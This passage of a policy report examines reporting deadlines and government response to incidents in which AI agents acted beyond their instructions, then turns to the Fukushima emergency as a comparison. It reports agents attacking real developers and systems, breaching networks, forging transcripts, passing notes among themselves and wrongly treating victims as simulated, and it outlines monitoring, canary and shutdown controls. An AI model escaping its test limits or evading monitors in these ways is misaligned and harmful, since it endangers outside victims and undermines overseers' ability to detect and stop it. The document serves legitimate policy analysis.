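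The project's maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI does not say in its report whether the maintainer alerted anyone or realised that an AI agent had written the code. AISI detected the incident separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

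Before publishing its report on 4 August, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, what had happened. They worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the GitHub users it had dealt with. The maintainer was presumably one of these users, but AISI does not say in the report who sent the notification or when. AISI also says it contacted other affected parties.

It does not say when it told Anthropic or OpenAI, or which ministers or other officials it informed. Anthropic knew by 4 August, because Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes its response from that day. The reports that AISI and Anthropic published together on 23 October mainly explain why the model behaved as it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) finds the unsanctioned actions in nine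 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, and AISI (2026) repeats that they caused no real-world harm. These findings do not help to date the first call between AISI and Anthropic. A developer may urgently need that call, since it could be running the same model elsewhere, so an agreement on government testing should set a deadline for the government too.

In a result from October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They warn that such reasoning could make monitoring harder. It might reassure someone who reads it, whereas an alarm on network traffic doesn't depend on what the model believes.

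AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them. It then resumed most testing, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. It also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for incidents it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI believes that it caught this incident late, through general security monitoring, and that a monitor built for the test could have caught it sooner.

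Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. That may be true of a sustained attack, but a single web form is much harder to spot. The false murder tip had been sent from one of Anthropic's own tests ten days before AISI's alarm, and the company did not find it for another two months.

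### What a deadline can shorten

| Incident | Occurrence to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to escalation | Escalation to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications (assuming 2026 dates) | About 4 to 5 months for the first; 3 to 9 weeks for the rest | About 1 to 2½ weeks | Not reported within the State Department; Anthropic told the White House task force a day later | Anthropic said the activity had already stopped |
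| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 1 day, to a meeting with police officials | Anthropic had already ended the test |
| Gemini breaches | About 7 to 13 weeks, if Irregular found them in late July | Google told in late July; no firm date for the companies or authorities | Not reported | Irregular fixed its systems some weeks before 18 September |
| AISI test | About 3 days at most | GitHub told within 7 days; no date for Anthropic | AISI's own staff took it up within minutes | All runs ended within an hour of the alert |

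AISI detected its incident far sooner than Anthropic and Google detected theirs because it had an alarm that did not depend on anyone reading transcripts. Its staff could also stop the test themselves. Reporting deadlines do not explain the difference. The testing agreements with CAISI could not have given Anthropic or Google the same protection because, as far as is known, they let officials examine models but not watch a company's own tests.

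Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. If a law had required it to tell the Philadelphia police within 72 hours, the notice would have been due on 1 October, six days before it came, and the police would have waited 75 days instead of 81. A 24-hour limit would have cut the wait to 73 days, and an immediate telephone call to 72. California's SB 53 would not have applied to the tip, since it injured nobody.

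With no deadline but a weekly check of the records of every test with internet access, Anthropic would have found the tip by 25 July. If the company had then taken the same nine days to pass the tip on, the police would have heard on 3 August, after 16 days. With both the weekly check and the 72-hour rule, they would have heard within 10 days.

Checking records every week would require a lot of reading. Software would have to do most of it, and it would miss some incidents and raise some false alarms. Legislators could instead start the deadline when a careful developer should have discovered the incident, but lawyers would argue about that date for months. It is easier to verify that a developer reviewed its records at an agreed interval.

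Late detection can also mean that evidence has already been deleted. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, warns that organisations typically keep their logs for only 90 days. The Philadelphia police heard on day 81, within that period. If the State Department kept its logs for 90 days, its record of an application filed in May 2026 would have been deleted by the end of August, more than five weeks before Anthropic called. The department would have had only Anthropic's account of what the model did. Agreements should therefore require both sides to keep logs for longer than detection is likely to take.

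### Whether voluntary reports are enough

Anthropic could fairly reply that nobody would have known about the visa applications or the tip without its voluntary search. The police learned of the tip only from the company, and there is no sign that the State Department had noticed anything. If a reporting deadline had started at discovery, Anthropic would have faced legal risk only because it searched. Hoefer points out that a candid report can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. AISI, too, published a detailed account of its own mistakes within a week.

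This is a good argument against penalising companies for what they find in old records, but a weaker one for leaving the search voluntary. The intervals above cover only incidents that someone found and disclosed, and nobody knows how many are in unread transcripts. TechRadar's article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, while its author's own tally from company reports and other documented cases is over 80.

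Google's case is the hardest for defenders of voluntary reporting to explain. Google knew about the breaches from late July, and the public learned of them because a newspaper asked. If Google had been required to notify the three companies and a named authority within 72 hours, the deadline would have fallen around the beginning of August, and there would now be a record of whether Google met it.

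## The US federal arrangements of autumn 2026

Between 29 September and 3 December 2026, the Trump administration took the first steps toward a federal arrangement for incidents like these. It obtained a signed pledge from six companies, created a task force, published guidance on agents that exceed their instructions and agreed on some dates. None of these steps creates a new legal duty to report an incident.

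### The accord and its dates

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", so the new term appears in the names of several offices and documents below.

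The signatories committed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities during training and deployment, and must "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the problems it finds are fixed. An independent outside auditor assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from those responsible for the other three layers.

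In the Hugging Face case, the first layer would be the tool that detected agents scanning OpenAI's network on 27 June. The internal team might have asked why staff let the test continue, an auditor might have found the agents' message board, and the board committee would have heard about both. That could have helped a great deal, but the reports stop at the board. None of the four layers includes notifying the government or a company attacked by an agent.

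Trump called the accord "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Johnson's description is more accurate. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises part of the terms as "police yourselves". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply.

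The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met administration officials. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same day, according to the White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

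The dates make some failures easy to see, since anyone can ask a company on 1 January to name its auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies will hire them a month before the companies must have any standards for an auditor to check.

### The task force's demand

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names its other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due by the start of February 2027.

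Its first test came within a week, when Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false murder tip. The task force responded that companies must report every incident immediately and repair the damage, calling this a national security duty. It also expected them to make amends to those affected. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports a warning that late notice would not be tolerated, but mentions no penalty.

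A task force of advisers can't create a legal duty by issuing a statement, but companies have reason to listen because its members run agencies with legal powers. The demand is too vague to serve as an agreement. "Immediately" could mean when an alarm goes off or when the company understands what happened, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken days or weeks after an alarm to reach that understanding.

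Clayton said on 17 October that a proper reporting process was a central priority and that the task force was considering making reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Michael took on designing the process. On 12 November he told the task force about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) reports that the government's statement on the meeting left open whether reporting would be voluntary.

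### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the most detailed federal document, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation from May (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), traces this work to the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing incident response plans.

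The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, but the operator must have set them to define the task or maintain human oversight. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. According to National Law Review, the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A single event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident.

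The definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so it is much better suited to early warning than California's. OpenAI's agents met it by 26 May, when they used a flaw in an internal service to reach the internet. They attacked Hugging Face more than six weeks later. The note one agent left for others on 12 May would arguably have been a near-miss. The Medicare breach also fits the definition. The Philadelphia tip probably does too, since the agencies list unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example, though Anthropic could argue that one web form was not "significant".

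Google's breaches are harder to classify, because the target Gemini attacked had the name its tester had given it. Google could argue that the model did what it was told. The better reading is that the test implicitly required the model to stay inside the simulation, but Google decides how to classify the breaches.

The word "uninstructed" also excludes actions that an attacker caused. If a criminal hides instructions on a web page that lead an agent to steal passwords, the agencies treat the theft as instructed. They also treat harmful actions as instructed if they result from a hidden flaw that someone planted in the model. The harm to the victim is the same whether or not an attacker was involved. Since nobody may know in the first hours whether there was an attacker, a reporting rule built on this definition should let a company report an incident before it has determined the cause.

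### The practices, stage by stage

The first two practices cover preparation. Operators should give each agent only the access its task requires, and route any internet traffic through a monitored gateway to a short list of approved addresses. They should pay special attention to ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved. The agencies tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This advice is sound because the service that OpenAI's agents broke through was a gateway of roughly this kind. Operators should also rehearse incidents, score their severity, set up a channel for outside reports and use independent auditors. Senior leaders should approve the risk before a run begins.

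Practices three and four concern detection. Operators should define what each agent may do and monitor the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. They can also plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. Agents must not be able to reach the monitors or the logs, and operators should attack their own monitors to find weaknesses. The agencies also warn that an agent's output may contain material designed to defeat whatever is reading it, which is a reasonable precaution given the forged transcripts at OpenAI.

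The fifth practice is to preserve model weights, logs with reliable timestamps, and records of actions that controls blocked as evidence. Humans should verify the key facts, and any AI system that helps them should come from a different model family than the system under investigation. Operators should also check whether similar agents took part. The sixth practice covers shutdown, and the seventh covers recovery.

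The last three cover reporting to affected parties, to the government and to the public. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want public disclosure, where appropriate, as early as feasible. They give no number of hours or days.

### Shutting down and starting again

The shutdown rules go further than OpenAI's did in July. Operators should have policies for stopping agents after unintended activity, after a control fails, or after a monitor fails or is tampered with. An operator who can no longer see what an agent is doing should therefore stop it without waiting for proof of harm. Systems should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents, while staff cancel any passwords the agents obtained and close any routes they left back in.

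MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop shared Gruetzemacher's concern that failures may outpace human responders. An automatic stop would at least have saved the five and a half hours that OpenAI's responders took on 19 July. But false alarms would also trigger it, and a company that loses a week of expensive training to one will be tempted to raise the threshold for a stop.

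Before restarting, operators should rebuild from copies they have verified, repair or report the flaws the agent used, and confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They should then check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Someone must record the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

OpenAI's restart on 7 July would probably have failed this test, because agents were back on the internet within two days. Replaying the agents' actions from June might have shown that the repairs were not enough.

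If the incident happened during training, the repair can also affect what the model learns. If a developer penalises a model every time a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to stop cheating or to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore ask for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect later. They are right to ask for this, but no developer can yet be confident of achieving it.

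The weakness of these rules is that the company applies them to itself. Its senior leaders decide whether the risk is acceptable, and they also have a release date to meet. National Law Review's account includes no official who can order a stop or must approve a restart.

### Outsiders whose systems an agent enters

The Mitiga executive objects in TechRadar that the practices neglect victims. By the executive's count, about half of the incidents developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time, so they were not part of the document's main audience.

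This is partly unfair, because the eighth practice is for operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through to reach another target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security staff. If OpenAI had followed this advice in August, Services Australia would have received a much more useful message than an email about a vulnerability.

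But the advice gives the victim nothing to enforce. It sets no deadline, and an organisation that suspects an AI agent has no right to a developer's logs. The executive also notes that the monitoring practice omits the accounts and access tokens through which agents act on other people's systems. Mitiga sells security services, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but this gap is real, since the attack on Hugging Face began with stolen credentials. The victim also has evidence in its own records of who logged in, when and with which token, which the agent didn't write and usually can't edit.

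NIST may fill some of this gap later. It plans to revise its general guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. It also wants to form a group of interested organisations that could rehearse incidents together.

### Who receives a report

| Arrangement | Binding? | Who receives reports | What the government undertakes |
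|---|---|---|---|
| Accord of 29 September, with December dates | No | The company's own board committee | No action after an incident |
| Task force's demand of October | Not by itself, though members' agencies have legal powers | Affected parties and authorities | No response or deadline announced |
| Ten practices of 16 October | No, but they point to existing legal duties | Affected parties; CISA and law enforcement where the law requires; two specialist centres voluntarily; the public where appropriate | None in National Law Review's summary |
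| Liability proposal of November | No; advice to agencies | Not settled | Possible restraint in enforcement for 12 months |

The two specialist centres are CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Operators should first file any report the law requires, then tell both centres about control incidents and near-misses, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why.

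An engineer whose agent has escaped on a Saturday might therefore have to consider contacting CISA, the FBI, the two centres, the task force and several state offices. Alerting many offices reduces the risk that all of them miss the message, but each may assume that another is handling it. Under the federal arrangement, no office is required to take charge, warn other likely targets or answer the company within a set time. Services Australia took nine days to get one email to the prime minister's office, and the US government has so far published no plan that would clearly be faster.

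CISA's position is especially odd because it receives mandatory cybersecurity reports and helped to write the practices, but has no place on the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, Geller (2026) reports that experts are concerned the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without CISA.

### When reporting is cheaper than silence

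Whether companies use these channels depends partly on what reporting costs them. Suppose a laboratory discovers that its agent broke into another company's server, and the victim hasn't noticed. A laboratory that cares only about money will report if

*cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of being found to have concealed*

The numbers in this example are invented. Reporting a breach costs the laboratory $20 million on average: $4 million from federal regulators, $8 million from states and private lawsuits, and $8 million in repairs and lost customers. If the laboratory stays silent, there is a 10 percent chance that someone else discovers the breach, and it would then lose $100 million because the concealment angers customers, courts and officials. Silence therefore has an expected cost of $10 million, half the cost of reporting, so the laboratory keeps quiet. It would report only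 if the chance of discovery rose above 20 percent.

| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | 10% × $100m = $10m | Silence |
| Full legal protection for reported incidents | $8m | $10m | Reporting |
| Protection from federal regulators only | $16m | $10m | Silence |
| Audits raise the chance of discovery to 30% | $20m | 30% × $100m = $30m | Reporting |
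| $1m fine for concealment | $20m | 10% × $101m = $10.1m | Silence |
| $150m fine for concealment | $20m | 10% × $250m = $25m | Reporting |
| $30m fine for the breach itself, reported or not | $50m | 10% × $130m = $13m | Silence |

Liability protection lowers the cost of reporting, but only by the share that the protecting authority controls. It must also be limited to companies that report. If the government also fully protected companies that did not report, the cost of exposure might fall from $100 million to $60 million. Reporting would then cost the laboratory $8 million and silence $6 million, so it would not report.

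The accord's auditors would make discovery more likely only if they could read the logs of internal tests and report to someone outside the company. If they report only to the board, the company can still keep their findings private.

Penalties encourage reporting when they punish concealment. A fine for a breach may make companies more careful beforehand, but afterwards the fine gives them another reason to conceal the breach. A fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of staying silent. But modest measures can work in combination. With federal protection and audits that raise the chance of discovery to 20 percent, reporting costs $16 million, while staying silent has an expected cost of $20 million.

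The model also helps explain delay. If the chance of discovery is 1 percent a week, waiting a week has an expected cost of about $1 million, and the laboratory may think another week of investigation is worth more than that.

The model explains the Medicare breach less well. Australia apparently had almost no chance of discovering the breach unaided, yet OpenAI reported it. Its staff may have thought reporting was the right thing to do, or that a colleague would leak the story. The model also assumes that the company knows about the incident, so it leaves out the risk that penalties discourage companies from searching their records.

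### The November liability proposal

In November the task force moved from threats towards incentives, but accounts differ on whom it meant to help. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences an AI attack overwhelms. Reuters also describes relief for victims, specifically operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and energy suppliers.

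If the relief is for developers, it directly reduces the legal risk they take by reporting. If it is for victims, that risk stays the same, but a bank that no longer fears its regulator is more likely to report an attack, which investigators may then trace to the developer. Because this makes discovery more likely, relief for victims could also encourage developers to come forward, as long as someone compares the reports.

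Either version is limited. Federal forbearance doesn't bind a state, and California sued OpenAI four days after the task force met on 12 November. A 12-month limit also leaves a company unsure whether an agency could act in the thirteenth month on something the company disclosed in the second month. Permanent protection for a reported incident would be more useful.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in December, already shielded companies from some legal risks when they monitored their networks and shared information about threats. Infobae reports that the government did not explain whether the new relief would replace the act or add to it.

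### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government's promise of restraint reassures a company only as far as the company trusts officials to keep it. Earlier in 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using the company's technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported in June that the case was still unresolved. It also quotes Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who feared that a government role in choosing who gets early access to models could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

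The dispute shows that a company that disagrees with one department can lose business with many other customers. A lawyer deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident to the same government would surely consider this, particularly as the official designing the reporting process works at the Pentagon. The June export order gives companies another reason for caution, since Anthropic had reportedly obtained the government's approval for Fable before officials made it withdraw the model.

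The dispute is mainly evidence about trust, since nothing indicates that the Pentagon misused an incident report or broke a promise to protect one. Anthropic signed the accord in September and reported its incidents in October, so the dispute did not end cooperation. But it does suggest that protections for companies that report incidents should be in a statute or an enforceable contract, which a court can apply even when the company is out of favour with the government.

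### Voluntary terms or a law

The administration argues that officials need frank information from companies and should not slow them down. Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that keeps the government informed without "holding people back". The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that legal risk deters disclosure, and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, raises the same concern about Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 called for. One can also argue for learning first and legislating later, and the accord acknowledges that turning its steps into law may make sense as the technology develops.

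Voluntary guidance can also gain legal force indirectly. National Law Review predicts that the ten practices will become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts and insurance forms. A company that restarted its agents without checking the monitors might then have to explain to a jury why it ignored federal advice, though only years after the emergency.

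Critics doubt that companies will volunteer bad news. The late notices of 2026 support that doubt, and Reuters reports that developers disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers had found them. Senator Mark Warner called Trump unserious about the risks of AI. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, but it would not cover developers that sell nothing to the military.

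The critics have the better case for requiring a first report. A short one takes little time to write, and a company that wants to behave well is at a disadvantage if its competitors can stay silent. But the administration is more persuasive about keeping later cooperation voluntary, because investigators learn more from engineers who speak freely than from lawyers who answer a subpoena. Clayton's task force is itself considering mandatory reports, so the two sides may be closer than they appear. A law could require the first report, punish concealment and protect what a company discloses promptly. It would still bind only the companies, though, unless Congress also told an agency what to do when a report arrives.

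## Fukushima, 2011: an emergency plan whose control centre failed

The American guidance covers what a company should report but very little of what the government must do next. Japan's nuclear law had set out the duties of both sides twelve years before anyone needed it on a large scale. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 and a tsunami more than 15 metres high knocked out the cooling of three working reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a power station run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). TEPCO sent its first notice within minutes. But the control centre where the company and the government were supposed to make decisions together barely functioned, and ministers and executives improvised for four days.

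### The arrangement under the 1999 law

Japan passed the law in 1999, after an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction at a fuel factory. *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, by the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, explains how the law worked.

The operator had to give two levels of notice. Under Article 10, a plant's superintendent had to notify the industry minister and local governments of events such as an operating reactor losing all AC power for five minutes. TEPCO's plan gave the superintendent 15 minutes to fax this notice to everyone at once. Article 15 covered worse events, such as losing every emergency system for pumping water into a reactor. For these, the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), checked that the event met the definition, the minister reported it to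 the prime minister, and the prime minister had to declare a nuclear emergency immediately. These triggers are much better than California's for AI, because an engineer can recognise them from the instruments and they apply before anyone is hurt.

After a declaration, most of the coordination was supposed to happen at an "off-site centre" within 20 km of the plant. Fukushima's was in the town of Okuma, about 5 km from the reactors. A deputy industry minister would come from Tokyo to lead it. Ministries, the prefecture, nearby towns and TEPCO would send people they had named in advance to sit on a joint council. The centre's head could not give orders to local governments unless the prime minister delegated authority. A computer system called SPEEDI would use data from the plant to forecast where radiation would spread. The plant's superintendent would still make decisions about the reactors,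 with support from TEPCO's head office. The government held a drill every year.

### From the first notice to the declaration

The tsunami struck at 15:36. At 15:42 the superintendent, Masao Yoshida, sent the Article 10 notice. It wrongly included two reactors that were already shut down for inspection, and TEPCO corrected it only in April. The mistake seems to have done no harm, which supports the case for short first notices that a company can correct later. By 16:45 TEPCO had also reported an Article 15 event, because staff could not read the water levels in two reactors and Yoshida assumed the worst.

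TEPCO also had a plan for absent leaders, which it needed because its president was travelling and its chairman was abroad. A managing director ran the head office's response until the president returned the next morning.

The notices probably made some difference. The Article 10 notice put several bodies to work at once. For example, the Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, heard at 15:59 and convened its emergency experts at 16:00. The industry ministry, however, had begun asking about the reactors right after the earthquake, so it would have heard the news that evening anyway.

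The declaration took longer. The minister reached Prime Minister Naoto Kan at 17:42. According to the Investigation Committee's final report, Kan asked about the risk of a meltdown and about the law, but the officials could not answer many of his questions and had brought no legal texts. Kan left for a meeting with party leaders at 18:12 and gave approval by about 18:30. The government issued the declaration at 19:03, more than two hours after TEPCO's report. In *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the committee concludes that Kan should have declared first and asked for details afterwards, since one reactor had no cooling and was getting worse quickly. The law required the declaration "immediately" but set no time limit in minutes, and nobody in the room seems to have insisted that Kan act at once.

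### Why the off-site centre failed

The earthquake cut the centre's power. An emergency generator started, but the shaking had broken its fuel pump, and it soon stopped. Most staff moved to the building next door and returned only after 3 a.m. The government's dedicated line had failed at 16:43, cutting off the video link, email and SPEEDI. Ordinary telephones were congested, then failed around noon on 12 March when the batteries at the phone company's base station ran out. Of the centre's six satellite phones, one had a poor connection and two were in vehicles outdoors, where rising radiation made them unusable.

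Staff also struggled to reach the centre. The deputy minister left Tokyo by car at about 17:00, got stuck in traffic and arrived by helicopter around midnight. At first only four government bodies sent anyone. The health ministry, which should have supplied the head of the medical team, did not do so until 21 March. Of six nearby towns, only Okuma sent staff, because the others were coping with tsunami damage and evacuating their residents.

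The centre also never received its delegated authority. NISA officials took a draft delegation order to a meeting with Kan about the declaration, but did not ask him to approve it. Staff at the centre repeatedly asked about the order and got no clear answer. They eventually acted as though Kan had approved it, and made decisions on evacuation. This was sensible, but a mayor who doubted an instruction would have had good legal grounds to refuse it.

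From 13 March the centre ran short of food, water and fuel, and radiation was rising. The building had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, although the interior ministry had warned about this in February 2009. The lack of filters may have mattered less than the inquiry first thought. Witnesses recalled indoor readings of 100 to 200 microsieverts an hour, but the final report puts the 15 March level at about 15 microsieverts an hour indoors, compared with 1,870 outside. The staff moved to the prefecture's offices that day, and communications improved. But members of the medical team left a nearby hospital before soldiers had finished moving its patients, and nobody stayed to tell the next rescuers which patients were still there. Those rescuers missed 35 patients in an annex.

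Most of these failures came from a few planning assumptions. In its *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011), the committee found that planners had not considered an earthquake and a nuclear accident happening together, so they counted on open roads, electricity, telephones and a backup building that was in fact full of people responding to the earthquake. Official preparations for severe accidents dealt only with internal causes such as broken machinery and human error, which would usually affect one reactor. The tsunami disabled three at once. NISA had not installed filters, partly because it expected a radioactive cloud to pass quickly. The centre's maps stopped 10 km from the plant, so when the evacuation zone grew to 20 km, staff could not tell towns where the boundary ran.

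### The evacuation orders

Most of the evacuation orders came from the prime minister's office, though the prefecture issued the first on its own.

| Time | Order | Direction of spread forecast by SPEEDI |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 20:50 | Prefecture: leave the area within 2 km | Not given |
| 11 March, 21:23 | Government: leave within 3 km, stay indoors up to 10 km | Not given |
| 12 March, 05:44 | Leave within 10 km | Out to sea until noon |
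| 12 March, 17:39 | Leave within 10 km of Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO plant | Not given |
| 12 March, 18:25 | Leave within 20 km | North until 20:00, then mostly out to sea |
| 15 March, 11:00 | Stay indoors between 20 and 30 km | Inland until early the next morning |

The Ministry of the Environment counts 51,207 residents within 10 km of the plant. More than 110,000 people eventually left their homes. The Cabinet Office reports that 339 hospital patients were still inside the 20 km zone after the evacuation.

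Nobody who made these decisions used the forecasts. The earthquake had cut SPEEDI off from the plant's data, so it could not calculate doses, but it still predicted the direction of spread from an assumed release. The ministry that ran it had no senior official in the room, and others thought the system was useless without the plant's data. On 15 March many people left despite the order to stay indoors, and some from Minamisoma and Namie may have travelled in the same direction as the radiation. *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation* describes evacuees in Namie's Tsushima district, where people cooked outdoors and children played outside. The committee accepts that the government might have drawn the same zones even with the forecasts. They would have helped in telling people when to leave and by which road.

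### What replaced the agreed channel

Under the plan, TEPCO was to report to NISA's emergency centre in Tokyo, which would inform the prime minister's office. NISA found TEPCO's reports slow and incomplete, so Kan's office bypassed the agency and summoned TEPCO's executives. One of them, Ichiro Takekuro, expected only to explain the situation but became the main liaison, using a mobile phone. Kan, several ministers and their advisers met first near the basement crisis centre and later on the fifth floor. The officials responsible for collecting information in the basement could not normally use mobile phones there and barely knew what the ministers were discussing. The ministers learned from television that the first reactor building had exploded at 15:36 on 12 March.

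A better channel already existed in the live video link between TEPCO's head office and the plant, which also connected to the off-site centre by dawn on 12 March. Almost nobody at NISA's emergency centre knew about the link, and NISA sent no one to the head office to find out. Until it installed a terminal on 31 March, NISA kept demanding faster information from TEPCO employees, who had to telephone their head office for it. NISA also could not properly check the company's account. Its inspectors left the plant at about 5 a.m. on 12 March because of radiation and lost communications. Four returned the next day and left again on 14 March, without ever going outside the emergency building to see whether water was reaching the reactors.

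At about 2 a.m. on 12 March, Kan decided that the off-site centre was not working and that someone had to see the plant. He left by helicopter at 6:15 and met Yoshida at 7:11.

At 17:55 that day, with fresh water scarce, the industry minister ordered TEPCO to pump seawater into Unit 1. Kan asked whether this could restart the nuclear chain reaction. The chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission did not rule this out, and none of the other experts present did so immediately. Kan asked them to study the question. TEPCO started pumping at 19:04, according to Fukushima Medical University. At about the same time, Takekuro, a company executive, telephoned Yoshida and insisted on a halt because the prime minister's office was still considering the matter, although Kan had only asked a question. Yoshida pretended to comply but told staff to keep pumping.

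A worse misunderstanding followed on the night of 14 March. Unit 2 was deteriorating, and TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, telephoned ministers to say the company might have to evacuate workers. He did not make clear that essential operators would stay, and the ministers concluded that TEPCO meant to abandon the plant. At about 4 a.m. Kan summoned Shimizu, who denied that TEPCO meant to do so. The committee examined recordings of TEPCO's video conferences and found plans to withdraw only some workers, though it could not fully explain the misunderstanding.

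Kan then proposed a joint headquarters inside TEPCO's head office, and Shimizu agreed. At about 5:30 a.m. on 15 March, almost 86 hours after the first notice, Kan arrived there to announce it. No law or manual provided for such a body. Officials could now watch the video link and question the company directly, and the committee found that information reached the government much better than before.

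### Interference or a necessary replacement

The Japan Times' *Tepco lashes prime minister's office* (2012) reports TEPCO's conclusion that senior politicians deepened the chaos by making requests out of touch with events at the plant. TEPCO had an interest in blaming them, but the government's inquiry partly agreed. The inquiry's committee thought it inappropriate for politicians to lead the work at the plant from the start, because the operator knew the reactors better. In most cases Yoshida had decided what to do before the politicians' advice arrived. But on several occasions, including over water for Units 2 and 3, TEPCO gave up measures it thought necessary because the prime minister's office advised something else.

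The evacuation around Fukushima Daini was another poor decision. Ministers ordered it after the explosion at Daiichi without discussing the condition of Daini's reactors, which were fairly stable. The town of Hirono then advised all its residents to leave, although only its northern edge lay inside the zone.

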